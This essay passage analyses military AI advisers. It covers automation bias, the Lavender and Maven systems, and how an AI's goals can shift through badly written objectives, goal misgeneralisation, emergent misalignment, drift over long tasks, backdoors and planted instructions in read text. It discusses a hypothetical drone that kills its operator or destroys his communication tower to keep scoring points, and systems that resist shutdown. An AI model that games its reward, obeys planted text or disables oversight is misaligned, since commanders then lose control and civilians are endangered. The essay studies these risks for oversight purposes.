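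Responsibility may not be enough to make people check a system's advice either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in a simulator. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. A commander's legal responsibility for a strike is therefore weak evidence that she examined the advice behind it.

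Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can itself mislead organisations, which tend to respond with training and new procedures that do not address all of the causes. A captain whose only information comes from the combat system will depend on it however well the navy has trained her.

### Who trusts too much, and who too little?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct.

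People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, and so trust it too readily.

These differences are modest, and the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Still, the differences suggest that a short course on AI could make a wary crew more trusting. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst, so the results don't support the idea that people always prefer machines.

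Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and education. On the easier trials, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

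Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the difference may come from three more years of living with AI. The cadets were also students, and none of them had to manage a tired crew or respond to an approaching missile.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of the easier trials, about as often as the public. This figure seems to include people who had already given the answer the AI recommended and so had nothing to change. If it counted only real rejections, the cadets would have ignored nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions, because only about half of the trials should have had correct advice. The figure is therefore probably not evidence that people distrust algorithms, although Kahn and colleagues present it that way.

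People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, saying its combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian. The Pentagon's investigation supports only the narrower claim that the crew misread or ignored a correct altitude reading.

### Advisers that can explain themselves

Older decision aids mostly gave a warning or an instruction. A language model can also give a page of reasons, which might help a commander find flaws in a recommendation or only make it more persuasive. No published experiment seems to have tested officers or intelligence analysts using language models to choose targets, so the best evidence comes from civilian tasks.

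*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) shows most clearly that plausible reasons for a wrong answer can badly mislead people. In the study, people labeled items with various kinds of help from an AI model. When the model was wrong, showing people its verdict with its evidence and reasoning roughly halved their odds of answering correctly, compared with having no help. The loss was smaller when they saw a verdict and a confidence score. It was not statistically significant when they saw the verdict alone, or evidence without a verdict, but some of those estimates were nearly as large as the one for confidence scores.

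*From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a less worrying result. With advice from an AI model, participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. Adding a language model's written analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy, or how often they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. If that also applies to targeting, written analysis would do little harm but would also be a poor safeguard.

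### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that draws on large databases of suspected combatants to recommend people in Gaza as targets. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of it based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. By that account, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack.

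The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but disputed the account. According to The Cove, the army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the reported figures baseless.

Citing later reporting in The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also say that the story about 20-second reviews was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and practice may have differed between units.

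The two accounts differ on who made the decision. If officers spent 20 seconds on each name, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. In 20 seconds a reviewer could do little more than read what was on the screen, so in practice Lavender would have largely determined who was on the list.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was the level of confidence that commanders required. A commander who lowers it from 90% to 80% might add thousands of people to a list without looking at any of their names. That is still a human decision, and it is easier to trace to a particular person than a hurried approval is. But the commander has decided only how many mistakes are acceptable and left the system to determine who will suffer from them.

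### Maven and the Pentagon's network of agents

The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where roughly 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Most of those 2,000 people were doing work that software now does faster. But some of them could have noticed that a building had changed use or that a source was unreliable. A commander who replaces them with Maven gets answers sooner but has fewer people who might know that an answer is wrong. The published comparison doesn't show whether this makes strikes less accurate, which depends on how many mistakes the larger staff caught and how many it made.

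In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents for managing battles, supporting decisions and selecting targets. Agents are AI systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the network would speed up commanders' access to information while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV.

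According to Just Security, the American company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Such systems, like other advisory software, fit poorly into the Pentagon's categories.

A network of agents could give a commander false reassurance. Suppose one agent summarises the intelligence on a building, another proposes a strike, and a third checks the proposal against the law of war. A commander who sees that all three agree may think three advisers have independently examined the case. But if the second and third agents worked from the first one's summary, and the summary left out a clinic on the ground floor, their agreement is no evidence that the clinic isn't there.

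More automation could also give commanders a better check. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This check might catch the missing clinic, because it would use information that didn't come from the first agent.

### The war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest known test of AI advice by American forces, but there is little public evidence about it. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to give senior commanders, within minutes, information that had once taken hours or days to get. Kahn and colleagues call AI decision support a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. American forces also used Anthropic's AI tools.

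These reports show that AI systems helped to prepare strikes, but not how often commanders rejected a recommendation, how long they had to consider each one, or what they could check without using the same systems. Readers can't infer any of this from the number of targets either. An army could attack thousands of targets quickly because software did the paperwork and left officers more time to think, or because officers approved almost everything.

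During the war, a strike hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV's report on the strike and the revised targeting doctrine doesn't attribute the strike to AI, and the general use of AI in the war isn't enough evidence to attribute this strike to it.

Armed forces made errors of this kind long before they had AI advisers. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military office, partly by relying on outdated maps. To blame AI advice for the strike on Minab, investigators would have to show that a system had recommended the school as a target, or had omitted or misrepresented information about it, and that this had affected the decision to attack. They would also have to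 find out what the person who approved the strike knew about the building from other sources.

### When is a decision the commander's own?

A commander who follows a system's recommendation is still deciding if she could have recognised a bad recommendation and done something else. She should usually follow an adviser that is usually right, so following it doesn't by itself mean she has lost the decision. The experiments and cases suggest five things to look for when judging whether she could have acted differently.

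The person approving a shot needs enough time to carry out a check first. If calling an aircraft and waiting for a reply takes 70 seconds, a 60-second window is too short for that check, even though it is long enough to approve the shot.

She also needs information that has not passed through the adviser. The Cove suggests that a legal officer should ask whether the unit can distinguish a target as lawful using evidence it holds "independent of the AI". A second screen showing the same system's interpretation of the same radar doesn't meet this condition, nor does a second officer who has seen only the first officer's screen. The Cove also proposes that the operator read out the system's confidence score before the commander approves a strike. That could be counterproductive, given what *Human-AI Complementarity* found about showing people confidence scores for wrong answers.

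She needs real alternatives, meaning other actions she is able and allowed to take. A captain who can warn an aircraft, turn away or wait has more of a choice than one whose screen lists three ways to shoot it down. A real alternative can carry risk, since waiting may be the right choice even if it exposes the ship to some danger.

Over a longer period, there should be a record of how often commanders refuse the system's advice. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring a subordinate's real authority partly by counting how often superiors overrule him. They warn that the count can mislead, because a subordinate may stop proposing things he expects his superior to reject. The same could happen with software if engineers adjust it to match what commanders have accepted. Few refusals might also mean that the system gives excellent advice.

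Exercises can resolve some of this uncertainty. Suppose trainers hide 20 wrong recommendations among 400. If a crew rejects 15 of the 20 and only a few of the other 380, it is using judgement. If it rejects only one of the 20, the system is in practice deciding. A crew that rejected 5% of recommendations at random would record about 20 refusals but catch only about one of the errors.

Finally, refusing must carry no special penalty. The Cove ends its discussion by reminding officers, "You can say no." But if every refusal leads to an inquiry and approvals never do, officers will learn to approve. Refusals should still be reviewed, since a captain who ignores a correct warning can lose her ship. A fair navy would judge both kinds of decision by the same standard, based on what the officer could have known at the time.

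### The patrol ship

The same captain, with the same advisory-only system, can pass this test for one contact and fail it for another.

| | Slow boat, 20 minutes away | Possible airliner, 3 minutes away | Fast missile, 10 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Several checks | One or two radio calls | None |
| Information from outside the system | Lookouts, radio, nearby ships | Flight schedules, radio, nearby ships | None that arrives in time |
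| Alternatives to firing | Warn, turn away, wait | Warn, wait with an interceptor ready | Jam it or risk being hit |

The decision about the boat is hers, as long as she can refuse the system's recommendation without a penalty and her crew have shown in exercises that they can spot bad advice. She may still follow the recommendation, but she can check whether it makes sense.

How much she really decides about the possible airliner depends on what the crew did beforehand. If they have the day's flight schedules and someone is listening to the civilian radio frequencies, three minutes may be enough to discover a mistake. Without either, she will spend the three minutes looking at the combat system's own display, and her approval will add little to its recommendation.

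With the fast missile, her authority over the shot is almost entirely formal, because ten seconds gives her time to follow the recommendation but not to judge it. The crew also have to aim and fire, so an advisory-only system slows the response while providing little of the benefit of human control.

She is more likely to make a genuine decision earlier, when she chooses whether to enter the strait. She may have days to get traffic data from civil aviation authorities, ask another captain who has made the passage, or propose a different route.

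But that earlier decision may depend on machine advice too. Suppose a planning agent at headquarters recommended the mission to the strait, the threat assessment came from the same network, and the admiral has approved every such recommendation for a year. The captain can then assume that a person chose her mission only if the admiral passes the same test. If he spent two minutes on the plan and had no other source of information, nobody may have been in a position to disagree at any point between the first analysis and the launch of an interceptor.

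## How could a military system's goals change?

An adviser that shares the captain's objective can mislead her only by getting something wrong, but a system whose goal has changed can fire on an airliner even when it has every fact right. The people who build, update and use a system can change its goal by accident, and an enemy can change it on purpose. Some philosophers think a sufficiently advanced system could also change its goal by itself.

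### What is a machine's goal?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. This definition fits the patrol ship's captain, who wants her ship and the airliners around it to stay intact, but it fits a machine less well because nobody knows whether a machine desires anything.

Researchers use the word "goal" for three things. A goal can be an objective that engineers write down, often as a score, such as ten points in training for each missile the combat system stops. It can also be a learned tendency, which is a result that a trained system's behaviour reliably brings about. Nobody writes this tendency down, so engineers have to infer it from what the system does. For a language model, a goal is often an instruction in context, such as "keep the tanker safe", which the model is given along with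 the other text for the task.

A system's score, its learned goal and its current instructions can all differ. For example, the score may reward stopping missiles, while the system has learned to fire at anything fast and has current instructions to hold fire. Goal change means any shift away from the goal that commanders set or believe the system has, so a system can have the wrong goal on the day it enters service, even if nothing inside it changes afterwards.

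In *Technical Report*, a study of AI agents that stray from their instructions, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) avoid the question of what happens inside the machine. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to treat a complex system as a rational agent with goals if doing so yields useful predictions. Such predictions are enough for a commander, who needs to know what a weapon will do next.

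### Malfunctions and new orders

When a combat system's interceptor hits an airliner, the system may have malfunctioned, for example because its radar failed. But it may also have tracked the airliner perfectly, picked the right interceptor and timed the launch well, all in pursuit of the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express this difference mathematically. They compare two explanations of a system's sequence of actions, τ:

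p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of those actions if the system is pursuing some objective, averaged over the objectives it might have. The right side is their probability if the system is a mechanism that isn't optimising anything. If the left side is larger on average but the system scores badly on the objective its engineers intended, the system is competently pursuing a different objective. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sides only for a small grid world, so investigators of a real shootdown would have to judge less formally.

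Ordinary accident investigations may miss such a case because they focus on finding the part that broke. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. After the shootdown, the ship's technicians could run every diagnostic and find nothing to repair.

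A lawful change of orders also changes what a system pursues, and a good system must accept it. If the admiral tells the captain to stop guarding the strait and escort a tanker, the captain's combat system should start protecting the tanker. Chin and colleagues list the ability to re-set goals as one requirement for being in control.

A change to a system's goals counts as new orders only if someone with the authority to make it did so, and the system's behaviour may not show whether that happened. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary AI system that reorders priorities across several levels of command. The system may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the new list of priorities would look the same in both cases.

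### Meeting a badly written objective

Engineers can't write down everything they want, so they choose a score that stands in for it. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that nobody wanted.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped develop its policy on autonomous weapons, gives an example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). A program trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game just before the last block fell, so it never lost. Scharre says such surprises usually come from a program that follows its directions literally or finds a loophole in its scoring, and rarely from higher understanding.

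Suppose the patrol ship's combat system is scored in training on the share of identified threats it destroys. It identifies 100 threats and destroys 80, for a score of 80%. If it leaves 15 of the 20 threats it would fail to destroy off its list, it destroys 80 out of 85 and scores 94%. The ship is no safer, and its crew don't know about those 15 threats.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

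The best-known military story about a badly written objective does not describe a real test. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a conference in London in May 2023. In the story, a drone was training in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator had the final say over each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send refusals.

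The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a correction to its report, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never tested a weaponised AI in this way, even in simulation, but he still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

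The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but its logic can be checked with numbers. Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth ten points each, and the operator refuses permission for four. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, and one that silences the operator and destroys all ten sites earns 100. If the trainers deduct 30 points for killing the operator, the drone still earns 70 by doing so. If they deduct more than 40, killing the operator earns less than obeying, but destroying the tower would still earn the full 100. Trainers who punish each bad method separately leave open every method they haven't thought of. They would do better to give no points for any site the drone destroys without permission.

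The story also requires a simulation in which the drone may strike unless the operator objects, so that killing the operator removes the only obstacle. If the drone needed approval and could not change that rule, killing the operator would gain it nothing, because a dead operator can't approve a strike. Hamilton's version has a person giving the final go-ahead, which sounds like approval. The War Zone therefore asked, in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, whether the system could have rewritten its own settings. It also asked why designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks.

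The simulated world would also have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could hit, and the drone would have to attack them often enough in training to learn that doing so increased its reward.

Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that had helped revise Directive 3000.09, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment showed the department was taking safety seriously. Jack Shanahan, the former head of its AI centre, said that the events could not have happened as described and that the department's review process would have caught anything similar. His claim about the review process is harder to accept, because reviewers depend largely on test results and the Air Force had never tested this scenario.

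### Learning the wrong goal from the right score

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when engineers have written the score correctly. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and only the coin earned points. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles, but it had apparently learned to move right rather than to get the coin.

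Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for a system to learn the wrong goal. Its training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in new settings, and there must be a simpler substitute for the intended goal that matches it in training but differs from it later. Neither condition is unusual, but the two together don't guarantee a wrong goal. Much depends on which goal is easier for the system to learn.

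A mediocre test score can look like partial success even when an agent isn't pursuing the intended goal. In a later experiment with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent apparently got most of the coins just because they were in its path, and the small difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters.

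The patrol ship's combat system makes the same kind of mistake if it learns to shoot down anything flying towards the ship, instead of learning to defend the ship without harming civilians. The two goals lead to different actions only for contacts that were missing from its training.

| Contact | Intended goal | Learned goal | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flying towards the ship | Fire | Fire | Yes |
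| Drone flying towards the ship | Fire | Fire | Yes |
| Airliner whose route passes over the ship | Hold fire | Fire | No |
| Enemy drone circling far off to guide missiles | Fire | Hold fire | No |

The crew would notice the error with the airliner, if too late. They might take the error with the circling drone for caution.

A system can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, though collecting keys earned no reward. A ship's combat system trained with few interceptors might similarly learn to save them, and keep saving them when the ship has plenty and needs to fire.

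More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in one corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area. For the patrol ship, adding a few airliners to the training data might or might not be enough, and the engineers would first have to realise that airliners are missing.

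### Retraining and updates

Armed forces update their software constantly, partly because their enemies keep changing tactics. Retraining a model on one subject can also affect its behaviour on others, because it adjusts internal settings that produce both.

Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 that language models given further training on a narrow task, writing computer code with security flaws, began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

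Other teams have since produced the effect with different material. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes retraining Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of its answers rated as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to correct the model by adjusting its internal signals as it ran. Depending on the method, its honesty score rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, higher than before the retraining, but 24.2% or 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned, which a test of honesty alone would have missed.

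Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, so some questions reveal it much more than others. The model's internal response to a question before retraining helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards, which might one day give engineers some warning. Among models that had learned the narrow task equally well, changing the pace of training didn't make any clearly safer. The retraining method may still matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares full retraining with a lighter method that adjusts far fewer settings, and describes the effect in Qwen2.5 models as "method-conditional".

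Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples. A navy is unlikely to train its planning assistant on advice it knows to be harmful. But to teach the assistant to plan faster, it might use records from a desperate campaign in which officers accepted heavy risks to civilians. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether such records would teach a model a broader disregard for civilians.

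### Drift over a long task

A system can also lose its goal while it works, without any retraining. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen in agents built on language models. In "commitment drift", the goal drops out of the text the model works from. In "binding drift", the goal is still in the text, but the model loses track of what the goal refers to. Suppose a planning agent has an order to protect one of two tankers. After three weeks of messages, a summary may leave out the order. Alternatively, the order and both ships may still appear in the text, but the agent sends the escort to the wrong tanker.

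Arike and colleagues tested for goal drift with a simulated investment fund. An AI agent received a goal in its standing instructions, such as maximising profit, and then read news and emails that pushed it towards a rival goal, such as cutting carbon emissions. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal with and without this pressure, and measured drift as the drop in that share. If the share fell from 80% without pressure to 60% with it, the drift was 0.2.

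All four models drifted to some extent. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the instructions were plainly worded, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was emissions. More forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write).

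In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, from 2025, and nearly all of them resisted the pressure for 30 rounds of trading. But when these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older, weaker model that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. This could matter on a ship, where a planning agent may inherit the log of the agent that ran the previous watch.

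Drift isn't always for the worse. In another of their tests, the agent was ordered to give insured emergency-room patients priority and was pressured to treat the sickest first. A drift score measures disobedience, and whether it does harm depends on the order.

Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite failure, in which an agent sticks to a goal that its superiors have replaced. They let each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually did. A commander could mistake this persistence for reliability until she needed to change her orders.

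Recent evidence from long tasks is more encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), AI agents built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, while the software condensed each agent's working text several times. The agents kept to the goal 96% to 100% of the time. On large projects, one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, departed from its original plan in 8.6% of its work near the end, but nearly all of that work still served the goal.

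When agents did go wrong, they mostly broke rules about how to do their task. That is a minor fault when the task is building a game, but a weapon's rules include whom it must ask before firing. A system could therefore keep pursuing its assigned mission and still commit a grave wrong by firing without permission.

### Tampering by an enemy

An enemy could change a system's goals in three main ways. It could slip altered examples into the data the system learns from. It could add a hidden trigger, so that the system behaves normally until a particular signal appears. Or it could plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working.

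Planted instructions work because a language model receives both its orders and its information as text. Richard and colleagues explain that a model may interpret text it has retrieved as a command, and that checking the text's format doesn't show that it is safe. Suppose the ship's planning agent reads public shipping notices to learn about local traffic. If one of them contains a sentence worded as an order to treat certain boats as friendly, the agent might obey it.

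Tampering with a system's goals differs from deceiving its sensors. An enemy drone that transmits an airliner's signal gives the combat system false information, but the system's goal is still to defend the ship. Better sensors could fix that, but they wouldn't help if an enemy had trained the system to ignore the drone. The secret loyalties that worry writers on coups are also tampering with goals, but by insiders instead of a foreign enemy.

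### Could a system revise its own ends?

In 2020 the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued that a machine with general intelligence might change its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work towards a fixed goal without guidance, but philosophers use the word for a stronger ability, deciding what one's goals should be. Totschnig argued that a general AI could gain this ability as its understanding of the world developed.

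The usual objection is that a rational agent would protect its goals, because it judges every option by its current goal, including the option of adopting a different one. If the combat system's only aim is to protect the ship, it will predict that a future version with another aim would protect the ship less well, so it will decline to change.

Totschnig replied that this objection relies on questionable assumptions about what goals are. It works best if a goal is fixed, clear and separate from everything else the machine knows, and "protect the ship" is less clear than that. A system that at first understands a ship simply as a hull may learn that ships have crews, that crews can abandon them, and that navies sometimes sink their own ships to keep them from the enemy. At some point it has to decide what protecting the ship means, and its answer may differ from the captain's. Whether this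 would be a new goal or a better understanding of the old one is partly a matter of definition, but the captain would face the same practical problem either way.

The objection is still a good reason to doubt that a system with a clear goal would deliberately abandon it. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because a system that protected its goals would also protect a wrong goal.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites Totschnig and claims that researchers have already seen AI agents modify their goals. It bases this claim on tests by Meinke and colleagues. But Arike and colleagues describe those tests as showing that models will secretly pursue a goal that their instructions strongly emphasise, which is different from inventing a goal.

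The closest experimental evidence is about systems that start to treat a means as an end. Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money, and then return to their main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents later drifted from their main goal. This drift looks more like habit than a decision about what to value.

### Which changes are likely?

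Nobody has published figures that could be used to calculate the odds of any of these changes in a military system, so the ratings in the table are rough judgements. "Narrow weapon software" means a program built for one job, such as the patrol ship's combat system. "General-purpose agents" means systems built on language models, such as a planning agent at headquarters.

| Cause | Narrow weapon software | General-purpose agents | What is missing |
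|---|---|---|---|
| Badly written objective | Likely if it learns from a score | Likely | Public reports from weapon trials |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Plausible if it learns from examples or a score | Plausible, and harder to spot | Tests on realistic military tasks |
| Retraining | New errors likely, broad change unlikely | Possible, and shown with harmful data | Tests with ordinary military records |
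| Drift over a long task | Very unlikely | Less likely in newer models | Tests lasting weeks, with an enemy interfering |
| Tampering | Possible through data or suppliers | More likely, because they read outside text | Confirmed cases in fielded weapons |
| Revising its own ends | Close to impossible | Speculative | Any clear example |

Software with hand-written rules and no learning avoids most of these problems, though its rules can still be badly written. A learned missile-defence program doesn't rely on standing instructions it could forget or shipping notices it could misread. But armed forces are starting to connect narrow systems like this to planning agents. If a planning agent chooses a narrow weapon's targets, the weapon can work exactly as designed and still serve whatever goal the agent has come to pursue.

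### Why testing beforehand can miss a change

Testers learn about a system's goal only from situations in which different goals would lead to different behaviour. Suppose they consider two possibilities about the patrol ship's combat system, that it has the intended goal or that it shoots at whatever flies towards the ship. After each trial,

new odds = old odds × (chance of this behaviour under the intended goal ÷ chance under the other goal)

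If every approaching aircraft in the trials is hostile, a system with either goal will fire, so the ratio is 1 and even 10,000 successful trials leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose the testers send a simulated airliner towards the ship. A system with the intended goal would hold fire 98% of the time, and one with the other goal 5%. If the system holds fire, that single trial multiplies the odds of the intended goal over the other by nearly 20.

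Testers who don't think of the airliner will test for it only by chance. If one random trial in 1,000 includes an airliner on such a course, 500 trials have a 61% chance of including none. A hidden trigger is harder to find, because an enemy can choose a signal so unusual that random trials would almost never produce it. Tests run before the system enters service can't detect an instruction planted afterward.

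A test can miss drift if it is too short or starts from too clean a record. Most of the models in Menon and colleagues' study would have passed a 30-round test, but several failed once they inherited another agent's mistakes. A planning agent in a trial usually starts with an empty log, while one at sea may have weeks of notes from earlier watches.

Retraining makes earlier test results out of date. Engineers can repeat the old tests on the new version, but emergent misalignment appears in subjects far from the new training material, where engineers have little reason to look. An update meant to improve a planning agent's fuel estimates might pass every fuel test but also change the agent's advice about prisoners.

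Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices described in public military documents, mostly American, British and from NATO. These practices usually assume that a system's objective stays fixed and that test results remain valid until somebody declares a change. An agent that keeps notes between watches breaks the second assumption, because its behaviour can change while the official record shows the same software. The review also found that testers have no agreed criterion for goal drift. Its conclusions are based on reasoning from documents, not experiments, and classified programmes may have better methods.

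Monitoring a system after it enters service would catch some of what earlier tests miss, but the monitors need something to compare its behaviour with. An alarm that goes off whenever the planning agent changes its priorities will also go off when the agent responds correctly to new intelligence. To tell a change in goals from a correct response, somebody has to know what the commander would have wanted in a situation she may not have considered yet.

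## Would a system whose goals had changed still obey?

Suppose the patrol ship's captain discovers that her combat system now shoots at anything that flies towards the ship, and she orders it to stop. If it stops, she goes without a weapon for a while but still controls the system, whereas if it keeps firing, she has lost control of it.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system properly although it does nothing to resist them, from active loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour undermines their oversight. Whether a change of goals would lead to active loss of control depends partly on what made the system obey before the change.

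### Why soldiers obey

In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes an elected government as a principal, who wants work done, and the armed forces as its agent, who does the work and knows more about how it is going. Officers can "work", doing what the government wants in the way it wants, or "shirk", following their own preferences, for example by delaying a policy they dislike. They are more likely to shirk if their preferences are far from the government's, and less likely if they expect the government to find out and punish them.

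In a much simplified version of this account, an officer obeys if

G < m · S

where *G* is what he gains by going his own way, *m* is the chance that the government finds out, and *S* is what the punishment would cost him. If going his own way is worth 10 to him and the punishment would cost him 40, he obeys as long as the chance of discovery is above one in four.

Most officers probably never make this calculation. They have sworn an oath, trained for years among people who take it seriously, and believe that the government has the right to decide even when it is wrong, so *G* is usually below zero for them.

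| What makes an officer obey | Nearest counterpart in a machine | If the machine's goal has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Oath, and belief in the government's right to decide | Training to defer to authorised people | The deference may have changed too |
| Drill and habit | Behaviour that training has strengthened | May fail in situations that training didn't cover |
| Monitoring | Logs, tests and outside checks | Still works if the monitors know what to look for |
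| Punishment | Shutdown, retraining or replacement | Deters only a system that loses something by it |

Monitoring can be much more thorough for machines than officers would accept for themselves. Engineers can record everything a system does, copy the system, and run the copies through a thousand simulated crises.

Sparrow argued that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, but deterrence requires only that the machine chooses actions by how they affect its goal. Shutting down such a system would stop it from pursuing its goal, so the threat of shutdown may deter it from misbehaving. But this also gives the system a reason to stop people from carrying out the threat.

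Many machines couldn't act on that reason. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that hasn't learned that people can shut it down and has no way to prevent them. Similarly, even if the patrol ship's combat system has learned the wrong goal, it has learned nothing about its own power supply, so it will stop when the operator cuts the power. It is harder to be sure about a planning agent built on a language model. Its training text includes a lot about switching off computers, and its users may have let it send messages, write software and start other programs.

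### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a simple model of a machine that can disable its own off switch. The machine is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to allow the action or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is valuable to her, but it isn't certain what that is.

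Suppose the patrol ship's planning agent can order the combat system to fire at a contact. It calculates a 60% chance that firing is worth +10 to the captain and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because the contact may be an airliner. Switching off is worth 0. The expected values are

fire at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch itself off: 0

ask and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the captain will stop the agent exactly when firing would harm her, so the agent learns from her decision whether to fire. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally for a person who always judges correctly. A machine that serves her never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

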